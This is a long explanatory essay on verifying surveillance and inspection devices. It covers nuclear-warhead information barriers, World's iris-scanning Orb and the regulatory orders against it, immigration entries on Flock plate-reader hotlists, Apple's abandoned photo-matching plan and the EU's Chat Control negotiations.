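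*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) distinguishes two requirements. The host needs certification, or assurance that the device releases nothing except the agreed answer. The inspectors need authentication, or assurance that the answer is true. A host that builds the device could hide a switch in it that shows a green light for a fake warhead, and inspectors who build it could hide a memory that keeps the radiation spectrum. So each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private.

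The host has usually had the advantage. Under the manual for TRIS, an American detector, protecting classified information is the more important requirement, so the host must provide the equipment (Kütt and Glaser, 2017). A slide in *Vintage Verification*, the same source, quotes a Russian weapons expert who attended a demonstration at a US laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

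An information barrier that no one has tampered with can still leak secrets. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but inspectors who could change the threshold between measurements would need only ten answers to find a secret value among 1,024 possibilities. The two sides therefore have to fix the threshold in advance. Timing can also reveal information, because a detector that stops after a set number of gamma rays finishes sooner when the source is stronger. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest making the device wait until an agreed time before displaying the result.

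### Attributes and templates

An attribute check tests whether the object has an agreed property, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation spectrum with that of a reference warhead, which the inspectors might pick at random from a deployed missile. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) compares the two methods.

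Attribute checks need no reference warhead, but a host might pass the check with a lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon. Template checks are harder to fool this way, and they can work with a simple detector in a few minutes, while attribute checks may take hours. But someone has to store the template, which is secret, and the inspectors have to trust that the reference warhead is real.

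### The UK-Norway exercises

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing an information barrier together in 2007. They built two prototypes from one design, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). Each had a gamma-ray detector and a box, made from standard electronic parts, that showed a green or red light and then deleted the data. The teams tested them on cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, this let them discuss every technical problem freely without spreading weapons knowledge.

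In a June 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britain supplied the inspectors. They used the barrier four times as the bomb's core went through dismantling, and the light was green each time. Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations.

The evidence was weaker than the inspectors' confidence suggests. The host had supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the inspectors had not authenticated it. None of their measurements could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem and left it unsolved.

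Keeping track of the object between measurements was laborious. The inspectors marked their seals with glitter set in adhesive, which forms a random pattern, and compared photographs to check whether anyone had swapped a seal. The comparison worked very well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors also outnumbered the host's staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

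The countries swapped roles in 2010 for an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Secrecy rules kept the Norwegian inspectors from seeing building plans or learning how the container was made. They could not identify routes by which the host might remove material, or judge whether it could fool the detector, so they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Inspectors and hosts grew friendlier as they worked together, and the paper warns that people can mistake the resulting trust for confidence in the process. A city council that has worked with the same camera vendor for years could make the same mistake.

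By then the teams had adapted the barrier to real plutonium. It tested whether the ratio of two isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, exceeded a threshold. They tried it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved its accuracy and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to learn which version was easier to authenticate. But they described the device as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

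### A detector built around a 1970s chip

Kütt and Glaser blame the lack of a workable barrier on distrust of the electronics. A modern processor has billions of transistors, so a few extra ones would be very hard to find. Their 2019 detector runs on an Apple IIe home computer, whose MOS 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors.

The 6502's designers worked in the 1970s, long before anyone thought of using it to inspect warheads, so they are very unlikely to have built in a way to cheat. The chip is also too slow to run much hidden software alongside its normal task. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from individual transistors, so inspectors would not have to rely on the manufacturer's account of the design.

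The detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then compares them with the template by calculating

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in bin *i* and Tᵢ is the number in the template. If a bin should contain 20,000 and the detector counts 20,400, that bin adds 400² / 20,000 = 8 to the total. Chance variation adds only about 1 per bin on average, so a high total points to a different object.

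Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and the same cobalt plus a weak caesium source as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. Glaser and colleagues later reported 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, all of which passed. That test shows that the detector reliably accepts a genuine item, but it included no fake, so it doesn't show that the detector would catch a substitute for a warhead.

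The later version stores the template on a punched card, which is easier to inspect than a memory chip. Before each measurement, the detector displays a hash of the card. The inspectors compare it with the hash they recorded when they tested the card on the reference warhead, so the host cannot switch templates. The card also holds extra data chosen by the host, which prevents the inspectors from guessing the template by hashing every plausible spectrum.

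The 6502 is only one part of the detector, which also contains a commercial power supply and a converter that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so although the design is old, the chip in a detector could be a recent copy with something added. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into examining the chips with X-rays or confirming when they were made.

Kowitt and colleagues removed the processor. Their circuit consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. They send a pulse of neutrons through the object being inspected. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy because slower neutrons arrive later. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs strongly and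 one in which it does not. Only 15 components carry the full signal. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps inspectors from working out the object's composition from the two counts.

The ratio between the counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which served as the fake. The difference was six times the measurement uncertainty. But the test objects were flat pieces of metal with very different compositions, which are much easier to tell apart than a warhead and a careful imitation. The neutron generator, the detector and the cables would also need checking.

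Someone has to adjust or rebuild the circuit by hand to make the device measure something else. This is an advantage for a purpose limit because nobody can change the device's function with a remote update, although Kowitt and colleagues count it as a drawback compared with a programmable device.

### Comparing warheads without recording them

An information barrier records secret data about the warhead and then has to protect it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording that data. Their method applies the idea behind cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs using neutrons instead of calculations.

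Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, and have no electronics. Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would collect 1,200 bubbles.

1. **Measure in private.** The host finds that the reference warhead blocks some of the neutrons, so that a detector at one position collects only 500 bubbles.
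2. **Preload.** The host exposes a fresh detector to neutrons until it contains the missing 700 bubbles, and covers it.
3. **Inspect.** The two sides place this detector behind the warhead under inspection and switch on the beam. A genuine warhead adds about 500 bubbles, for a total of 1,200.

The host prepares a detector for each position in the same way, so a genuine warhead leaves about 1,200 bubbles in each, whatever its design. The inspectors already know that number, so they learn nothing new. A fake that let through enough neutrons for 650 bubbles would bring the total to 1,350. The inspectors would notice the extra 150, because chance variation is about √1,200, or 35.

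The host could cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host must present a set of detectors for every item, and the inspectors randomly assign the sets to the items. With ten items and a one-in-ten chance that a mismatched set passes, a cheating host escapes detection at most 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 19% of the time. A second independent round reduces this to under 4%.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood, and could confirm a matching arrangement and recognise significantly different ones.

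In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues thought the inspectors' last-minute choice could be valuable in other schemes too. But they showed that a failed test can reveal the secret. If the beam did not switch on, for instance, the inspectors would see the preloaded bubbles, which are a negative image of the warhead. A slight misalignment could expose the warhead's edges. The method also proves only that the items are alike, so without a trusted reference warhead, they could all be empty containers.

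### One unit for use, nine to take apart

Once a detector has measured a warhead, the host may refuse to let inspectors examine the detector in case it still holds secrets. The inspectors can examine identical units instead. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes how inspectors choose one copy for the measurement and take at least one other to their own laboratory.

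Suppose the host supplies ten units, and the inspectors draw one for use and take the other nine apart. If the host has altered one unit, it goes undetected only if the inspectors draw it for use, a one-in-ten chance. Altering more units does not help the host, because at least one altered unit will be among the nine taken apart.

Examining fewer units weakens the protection considerably. If the inspectors take apart only one of the remaining nine, the host's best strategy is to alter five of the ten. The chance that the inspectors use an altered unit and examine an unaltered one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%.

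These figures assume that an examination always finds the alteration. If each examination has only a one-in-ten chance of finding it, the host can alter all ten units and still pass all nine examinations 39% of the time (0.9⁹). If the alteration is undetectable, the host always succeeds. Random selection therefore offers little protection when all ten units contain a modern chip with the same hidden circuit, but much more when the units are simple enough to check completely.

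The procedure also works when the inspectors supply the equipment and the host fears a leak. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the host take apart all but two of *n* copies. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or 2.2% for ten copies, which is the chance that two altered units are the two left intact. With ten copies, a single altered unit would be left intact one time in five, and one may be enough to leak a secret.

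Joint design gives the examiners something reliable to compare the units with. In MacArthur and colleagues' scheme, both sides develop the detector together, keep reference copies and reject any part they do not fully understand. Either side can veto the design, and under most treaties the host knows it will be the inspector on another visit.

Neither joint design nor random selection protects a unit after the draw, when it may stand in the host's building for days. MacArthur and colleagues stress that random selection gives the inspectors time and privacy for their examination, but that they then need continuous custody of both units to know that the two are still identical. Seals can show whether someone has opened a unit if they stay attached and the inspectors check them. Both sides also seal the spare units and jointly test the chosen detector before using it.

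### What a street sensor could borrow

A city that wants to count pedestrians could have its engineers, a privacy group and the data protection authority agree on a simple design. Before installation, the three parties could pick units at random to seal and install, then take the rest apart. This would be wasteful with expensive cameras but affordable with cheap counters. They could later repeat the draw among devices already on the street.

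The counter could use infrared beams and a circuit with no processor, so it would never form a picture. Limiting its output also helps, but less than in a warhead inspection, which ends after a few results. A street sensor reports all day, so one rigged to leak data could hide far more in its output.

Simple chips are too slow for AI vision. An image classifier such as ResNet-50 needs about four billion multiplications per picture. A 6502 runs at 1 MHz and takes roughly 100 clock cycles for each multiplication, so one picture would take it more than four days. Recognising a face or finding a stolen car in traffic requires a modern processor, which neither the city nor the privacy group could check transistor by transistor.

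The people being filmed are also in a weaker position than either side in an arms inspection. Like the host, they have something to hide from the device. But a host can examine a detector in its own laboratory, guard it, and refuse to let it near a warhead, while pedestrians have no such control over a device on the operator's property. They also have no inspectorate with the staff and equipment of a nuclear state.

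A data protection authority such as France's CNIL could act for them. It can already carry out inspections, but to follow the arms-control model it would also need a hardware laboratory, the right to seal cameras and return unannounced for years, and the power to reject a device before anyone installs it.

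## World's iris-scanning Orb

The Orb is a camera about the size of a football that scans people's irises to check that they are human and have not registered before. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, makes it for World, a project launched in July 2023 as Worldcoin. People who pass the check get a World ID, a digital credential for showing websites that they are not bots, and often some of the project's cryptocurrency. Nearly 18 million people had registered by April 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Точна причина невідома* (InternetUA, 2026).

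Unlike a street camera, an Orb scans only people who step up to it, and its declared purpose is precise enough to test. Its maker has published much of the design and paid for outside audits. Even so, authorities in at least six countries have ordered the project to stop scanning, stop paying for scans or delete data.

### From an iris to a registration

Bavaria's data protection authority for private companies, BayLDA (2025), set out the registration process in a decision on the project:

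1. **Agree.** The user installs the World App, which creates a private and a public key. After consenting to the use of biometric data, the user shows the Orb a code on the phone's screen.
2. **Check for a live person.** AI software in the Orb looks for signs of trickery, such as a contact lens with a false iris pattern.
3. **Compute the iris code.** The Orb photographs the irises. A filter turns the texture at each point into a complex number, and the Orb records only roughly where that number lies. The result is a string of zeros and ones.
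4. **Compare.** The Orb signs the iris code and sends it to servers, which compare it with the code of everyone already registered.
5. **Register.** If nothing matches, the servers store the new code and add the user's public key to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The private key stays on the phone.

*Large-Scale MPC* (2024), a technical paper on the comparison, gives the length of an iris code as 12,800 bits. A mask marks the bits to ignore, such as those an eyelid has spoiled. The servers calculate

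distance = differing usable bits / all usable bits.

Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, while two scans of the same eye differ in far fewer. Because people tilt their heads, the servers try 31 slightly rotated versions of each new code. Checking both eyes takes 62 comparisons per registered person, or about 1.1 billion for 18 million people.

When someone later uses their World ID, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the blockchain, without revealing which one. The website can verify that the visitor is registered, but the proof doesn't reveal who they are. However, BayLDA found that Worldcoin always received the user's IP address.

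### Comparing a code that nobody stores whole

Until May 2024, the project kept all iris codes as plain text in one database. It then switched to secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without any of them holding all the data.

For example, suppose two four-bit codes have each bit written as 1 or −1. If the stored code is *d* = (1, −1, −1, 1) and the new one is *c* = (1, −1, 1, 1), multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 2, which is the number of matching bits (three) minus the number that differ (one).

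1. **Split.** The system picks random numbers *s*₁ = (5, 3, −2, 7) and calculates *s*₂ = *d* − *s*₁ = (−4, −4, 1, −6). Each party stores one of these shares, and the system deletes *d*.
2. **Compare separately.** The first party multiplies *c* by its share and gets 5 − 3 − 2 + 7 = 7. The second gets −4 + 4 + 1 − 6 = −5.
3. **Add.** The sum is 7 − 5 = 2, the same as before.

The real system uses numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a single share looks completely random.

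In the first version, the two parties were Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and Worldcoin Europe, which belongs to the foundation behind the project. Both used Amazon's cloud, and both received every new code whole to compare it. BayLDA concluded that the foundation could easily recombine the shares because both companies had to follow its instructions. The foundation replied that its contracts forbade this and included a penalty, but BayLDA pointed out that the foundation could waive the penalty.

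The trade publication Biometric Update reported that the project later moved to three shares. A third share helps most if an independent body holds it, and BayLDA suggested it might assess such an arrangement differently.

Splitting iris codes into shares makes them much harder to steal, but it does not restrict their use for comparison. As BayLDA noted, the foundation can recognise a person by their iris without ever recombining the shares. A government with a suitable scan of a suspect's eye could order the foundation to search for a match in the same way.

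After these changes, the data were spread over four places:

| Place | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Orb | No lasting copy of the iris code; no lasting copy of the images unless the user agrees to share them |
| User's phone | The private key, and iris data under a later "self-custody" design |
| Servers | Shares of the iris code; encrypted images from users who agreed to share them |
| Blockchain | The public key, without the iris code |

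### What the maker has published

Tools for Humanity publishes the Orb's engineering files and says its goal is transparency and, "eventually, the ability to verify our claims". An inspector could open an Orb and compare it with these files, but a customer about to be scanned cannot.

Much of the software is public too. Worldcoin's *How we do open source* says the project keeps some code private, either because it detects fraud or because another company owns it. The private code includes parts of the firmware, the software that controls the hardware directly. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the published version of the Orb's main application also leaves out its fraud checks. It is reasonable to keep these secret, since publishing them could help people register with a fake eye. But without the missing code, outsiders can't use a reproducible build to check that the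 software on an Orb matches the public source.

*Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) quotes the company's product chief, Tiago Sada, as saying in October 2026 that "everything is open source and auditable". But in 2024 the foundation had argued to BayLDA that nobody else could link an iris code to a person because its algorithm for generating the codes was proprietary and not public. BayLDA rejected this argument because the algorithm was a slightly modified version of the standard one. Blockworks had also reported that the iris recognition software was already open source.

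The Orb also has secure boot, which is meant to stop it from loading software its maker has not signed. A security chip signs each iris code with a key, so the servers can reject codes from a counterfeit Orb. Both protections serve the company, which decides what software to sign and checks the iris code signatures on its servers. Neither gives the person being scanned a measurement of the Orb's software to compare with a published value, so an outsider cannot confirm that a particular Orb runs the published code.

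### The audit of version 3.0.10

The most detailed outside evidence about the Orb comes from the security firm Trail of Bits, which Tools for Humanity hired in 2023. Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap (2024), in *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review*, describe three weeks of work by three consultants. They had the source code and could log in to two test Orbs, one of which the company had unlocked for them. They examined four claims:

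- In a default registration, the Orb sends no personal data except the iris code and stores none permanently.
- If a user agrees to share images, the Orb encrypts them and cannot decrypt them again.
- The Orb takes nothing from the user's phone except the information in the displayed code.
- The Orb sends the iris code only once and does not store it permanently.

The consultants found nothing that contradicted the first, second or fourth claim. For the third, they found that the scanner also accepted other types of barcode, but they did not find that it extracted anything else from the phone. They reported 12 issues. The only severe one involved memory errors in the software that reads the displayed code, which a malicious image might have exploited. Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin* (2023), a summary of the results, lists seven issues as resolved, three as partly resolved and two as unresolved.

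This is good evidence about the code the consultants read, but the company and the auditors had agreed to exclude much of what a suspicious user would want to know. The audit did not cover the servers, the hardware, the start-up software, the security chip or attacks by malicious employees. Czarnota and colleagues assumed good intentions and did not look for hidden malicious software on the test devices. Attesting that Orbs in the field match the claims was an explicit "non-goal".

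That exclusion matters because, according to the audit, the Orb's software includes an option to write iris codes to its log. The company leaves the option off when it builds software for the public, but someone could build a version with it on, which would break the fourth claim. Attestation would reveal that change.

The consultants reviewed version 3.0.10 of the Orb's software, but by the time the company released the report in March 2024, Orbs were running version 4.0.34, according to Coinlive (2024), a cryptocurrency news site.

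Another firm, Least Authority, has audited newer parts of the system. Its *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) lists one issue in the code that compares shares, a reliance on outside software with known flaws. The *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade Security Audit Report* (2025) lists missing checks on proofs and a failure to distinguish left irises from right ones in the "self-custody" design for phones. The *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) covers the software for proving that someone has split an iris code correctly. It identifies a missing check that would have let one person sign up several times, defeating the Orb's declared purpose without exposing anyone's data.

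### Orders over children, payment and consent

Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to stop collecting data in March 2024, using an urgent procedure under the GDPR. By then the Orbs had scanned about 400,000 people in Spain, according to Biometric Update. The law firm Letslaw says the agency acted because the project gave people too little information, collected data from minors and did not let users withdraw consent. The company accused the agency of ignoring EU law and challenged the order, but Spain's National Court upheld it. In June 2024 the company made a legally binding commitment to keep its Spanish operations suspended.

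Portugal's regulator imposed a 90-day suspension, also over the scanning of minors. *Portugal orders Worldcoin to stop collecting iris biometrics for 90 days* reports that the regulator found the project had no mechanism for checking users' ages. At the time of BayLDA's investigation, users only confirmed in the app that they were at least 18. Attestation could have shown that the app always asked for this confirmation, but not that users answered truthfully. The company later tightened its age restrictions.

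Other authorities objected to the use of cryptocurrency to pay people for scans. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator banned the company from paying for scans because the money interfered with people's decision to consent, according to The Record's *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman from paying citizens*. Kenya's government had suspended scanning in August 2023. On 5 May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the project had not properly assessed the risks and had used cryptocurrency to induce consent. The court ordered the project to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days, under the data commissioner's supervision.

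Thailand's regulator followed on 24 November 2025. It found that collecting iris scans in return for payment broke Thai law, and ordered the deletion of 1.2 million scans (The Record, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, 2025). The company paused scanning there and planned to challenge the order in court (Biometric Update, *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*).

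The foundation generally defends the scheme as voluntary. Altman told a privacy conference in 2025 that people need time to get used to new technology (reported in IAPP, 2025). But the same payment may be trivial to one person and very hard for another to refuse. Deciding whether the payment undermines consent requires a judgement about people's circumstances, and measuring the Orb's software doesn't help with that.

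Attestation is more relevant to the deletion orders because it could cover the program that destroys the data, as with Flock's scans. A supervisor would still have to look for copies made earlier.

### Bavaria's decision

BayLDA acted for the whole EU because the project's European offices are in Bavaria. It began investigating in April 2023, before anyone had complained, and inspected two companies' offices that September. In December 2024 it reprimanded the foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024. It also ordered the foundation to delete the codes and shares it had collected through its European business, to obtain explicit consent for keeping such data in future, and to let people have their data erased.

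The project used each iris code in two ways but asked for consent to only one, comparing a new user's code with those already stored. It also kept the code and compared later users with it, relying on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, which needs no consent. BayLDA required explicit consent for this second use too. The foundation also argued that the shares were anonymous and so outside the GDPR. BayLDA answered that the project used them to tell one person from another.

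The right to erasure conflicts with the Orb's purpose more directly. If the servers delete someone's iris code, that person can register again and may collect another payment. The foundation said that letting users erase their iris codes had already carried significant costs, and that relying on consent, which users can withdraw, would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system. This seems overstated, because the project could cancel the old World ID whenever it deleted an iris code, so each person would still have only one valid ID at a time. But websites could no longer ban someone permanently, since a banned user could delete the old ID and return with a new one.

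The foundation offered deletion from 2 April to 8 May 2024. It then announced that it had deleted all the iris codes but said it had no duty to delete the shares. A signed measurement of the servers' software might have confirmed that the software rejected deletion requests, which would have been evidence of the breach rather than a defence against it.

BayLDA could have used such evidence on other points. It could not yet verify that the plain-text codes were gone, so it ordered their deletion as a precaution. It based its account of the new system on company slides and contracts, and postponed a detailed technical examination. It also left the security of the Orb and the World App for a later stage because checking them would take a long time.

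According to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024), the deadlines for the main orders start only when the decision becomes final, and the company said it would appeal. Damien Kieran, then the company's privacy chief, said the decision concerned practices the company had abandoned. That is largely true of the plain-text database, which the project replaced in May 2024 after BayLDA told it that its security was inadequate. But his statement does not answer the finding on erasure, which also covered the shares.

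### From proof of personhood to proof of identity

World set out to scan a billion people and has reached less than 2% of them, which gives it a reason to find new uses for the ID. *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* (Gil, 2026) mentions a scheme to keep bots from buying concert tickets. In April 2026 the company announced links with the dating app Tinder, the video service Zoom and the electronic signature service DocuSign. In October it presented three identity tools for banks, according to *Sam Altman's World Launches AI Identity Tool to Fight Deepfake Banking Fraud* (The420.in, 2026).

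World originally promoted its ID as a way to prove that someone is a unique human without revealing who they are. Selling tickets only to humans fits that purpose, since the seller needs to know only that each buyer is a different person. The Zoom service goes beyond it, because a blue badge shows that a participant is human and is also the person they claim to be, as Nusca reports. To get the badge, the participant uses the phone's camera and an app that checks against the encrypted record from the Orb.

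Attestation of the Orb might not reveal this change, since the Orb can keep running the same software while the company adds services to its app. A limit on such uses would have to bind the company, through the consent users gave or a law.

Several financial firms are adopting the service and plan to keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. Brazil's regulator worried that paying people could sway their decision to be scanned. Refusing may be even harder for an employee whose company expects a badge on sensitive calls.

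## Secret match lists: Apple's photo scanning and police plate lists

World can add uses for its ID without changing the Orb's software. Similarly, when a sensor checks its data against a match list, whoever edits the list can change the sensor's purpose without changing its program. A plate reader that flagged only stolen cars yesterday can flag cars linked to immigrants today. Residents usually cannot read the list, sometimes for good reasons.

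### Immigration entries on police plate lists

Even when no officer runs a search, Flock's plate readers also compare every passing plate with "hotlists" and alert the local police to a match. Many agencies use lists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC). EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) revealed in June that agencies across the country use one of these lists that contains vehicles ICE is looking for.

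The FBI divides its lists into topics, such as "Stolen Vehicle", "Missing Person" and "Gang or Suspected Terrorist". According to Flock, local agencies add and remove plates, and the FBI curates and distributes the lists. But only ICE may enter or maintain records in the "Immigration Violator" topic. According to the NCIC operator manual, which EFF quotes, this topic covers people deported for trafficking or serious violent crimes, but also foreign-born people who have broken any section of the main immigration statute. Some entries rest on administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. ICE can include a plate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person may be driving the vehicle, so the car could belong to a relative or an employer.

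Each agency chooses its topics from a drop-down menu in Flock's administrative software. If an agency selects "Immigration Violator", its own officers receive the alerts and ICE does not, although the officers may call ICE or stop the car themselves.

The police in Sparks, Nevada, list immigration enforcement as a prohibited use on their public Flock page, but EFF found through public records requests that they use the immigration topic. Flock's keyword filter and offence menu could not have prevented this, because nobody types a reason for an automatic alert. Of the 13 agencies that had answered EFF's requests, some had the topic switched on and others had it off. The police in Abington, Massachusetts, and Akron, Ohio, refused to release the information.

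EFF points out that the box is easy to untick, but that one error or policy change could turn it back on. If the cameras' servers attested to their settings as well as their software, anyone could see which topics an agency had selected without filing a records request. That would have exposed the contradiction in Sparks. A local officer could still enter a plate for ICE under another topic, because attesting to the settings doesn't verify that the topic given for each plate is true.

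### Fingerprints of pictures

In August 2021, Apple planned to detect known child abuse images as people uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The plan used a list that Apple itself could not read. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally possess such images. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) explains that Apple would therefore receive only the images' fingerprints.

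These fingerprints are perceptual hashes. Unlike the cryptographic hash in an attestation, a perceptual hash should stay the same when someone crops, resizes or recompresses a picture. When Apple tested its version, NeuralHash, it got three false matches from 100 million ordinary photographs and none from about 500,000 pornographic images of adults.

Defeating the system is easier than those tests suggest. *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications* (Teague and Cohney, 2024) describes ways to alter a picture so that it looks the same but has a very different hash, or to compress it into a file that the recipient unpacks. An attacker can also make a harmless-looking picture with the same hash as a forbidden one.

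### How the private matching worked

Apple wanted to find matches without showing phone owners the list or learning anything about their other photos. *The Apple PSI System*, a paper on the cryptography, calls this method threshold private set intersection. In simplified form, it works as follows.

1. **Combine the lists.** Apple collects fingerprints from at least two child-safety organisations in countries with different governments. It keeps only the fingerprints that organisations in both countries have supplied.
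2. **Blind the entries.** Apple replaces each fingerprint *x* with H(x)^α, where H is a hash function and α is a secret number. It includes the blinded list in the phone's operating system, along with two public numbers, g and g^α.
3. **Lock a voucher.** For a photo with fingerprint *y*, the phone looks up the entry P at the place in the list where *y* would be. It picks random numbers β and γ and calculates Q = H(y)^β · g^γ and S = P^β · (g^α)^γ. It sends Q to Apple with a voucher that it has locked using S.
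4. **Try the lock.** Apple calculates Q^α. If the photo matches, P equals H(y)^α, so Q^α equals S and the voucher opens. Otherwise Apple gets a useless number. The phone never learns the result.
5. **Wait for the threshold.** Each matching voucher gives Apple one point on a curve that hides another key. Two points are enough to draw a straight line, but this curve takes about 30. With the key, Apple can see low-resolution copies of the matching photos and no others.
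6. **Review.** A second, independent hash checks these copies. An Apple employee then looks at them and, if they show child abuse, disables the account and reports it to NCMEC.

The phone also replaces some real vouchers with fakes that contain only noise, so Apple can't count the matches in an account below the threshold.

Apple chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. It assumed one false match per million photos, about 33 times the rate in its test. An account with five million photos would then average five false matches, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion. This assumes the errors are unrelated. An attacker could break that assumption by sending someone dozens of doctored pictures, which is why Apple added the second hash.

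Apple also planned to publish a root hash of the blinded list for every version of its operating system. Users could compare it with the root hash shown in their phone's settings. Since everyone would receive the same operating system, Apple could not secretly give one person a different list. An outside auditor could visit Apple and confirm, without seeing any images, that it had combined the organisations' lists correctly.

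The public would have learned much more from these checks than it does from Flock's menu. But the checks concern how Apple handled the fingerprints, so an auditor who followed every step would still not know what the pictures showed.

### The argument over other pictures

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (October 2021), by Abelson and colleagues, made the best-known case against such systems. According to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the EU debate, it concluded that scanning on people's devices is in effect mass interception spread across every device. Once phones can search for one kind of picture, a government can demand that they search for another without any change to the matching software. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) record that civil society groups especially feared that foreign governments would press for this kind of expansion.

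Teague, whose talk with Cohney drew on work by the team behind that paper, gave an Australian example. The national broadcaster, the ABC, used leaked text and pictures to report alleged war crimes by Australian forces in Afghanistan. Police raided the ABC to identify its source. If phones had been scanning for listed pictures, the police might have tried to add the leaked ones to the list and wait for a match.

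Wrong entries can also get onto a list by accident. According to Teague and Cohney, Irish police reported that more than 10% of the images they received from NCMEC in 2020 were not child abuse material. Those were images sent to police, so a match list's error rate could be quite different.

Apple replied that a government would have to corrupt organisations in two countries and then Apple's reviewers. If someone slipped a picture of a protest into the match list, the reviewers would see that it was not child abuse and file no report. Apple promised to refuse all requests to add other content or to report people for it.

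The rule about two countries would have hindered a government acting alone, but it would have been less of an obstacle to close allies that both wanted to find a leaker. The human review was a stronger safeguard because someone would have looked at the picture itself. But the reviewers would have worked for Apple, and a country where Apple sells many phones could have passed a law requiring them to report other material. The threshold would have helped the ABC's source only if the phone held fewer than about 30 listed pictures, and Apple could have lowered the threshold in a later update, though not secretly.

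Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative, it explained that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, a reason close to the one its critics had given. It also warned that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves.

### The EU's scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse. Opponents call the law Chat Control. The original text covered even end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. As of 5 December 2026, the EU has not adopted the law.

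EU member states approved a new negotiating position in November 2025 that dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. A critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) objected that it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the law. An interim regulation adopted in July lets companies scan unencrypted content voluntarily until 3 April 2028.

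The remaining dispute is over what companies may look for and whose messages they may search. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November records that at least nine member states want to allow voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require a judge's approval, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

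A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). The next round is planned for 8 December, and important points were still open on 2 December (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). On 1 December, nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, is pressing Ireland, which is leading the talks for the member states, to reach a deal "without delay" (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

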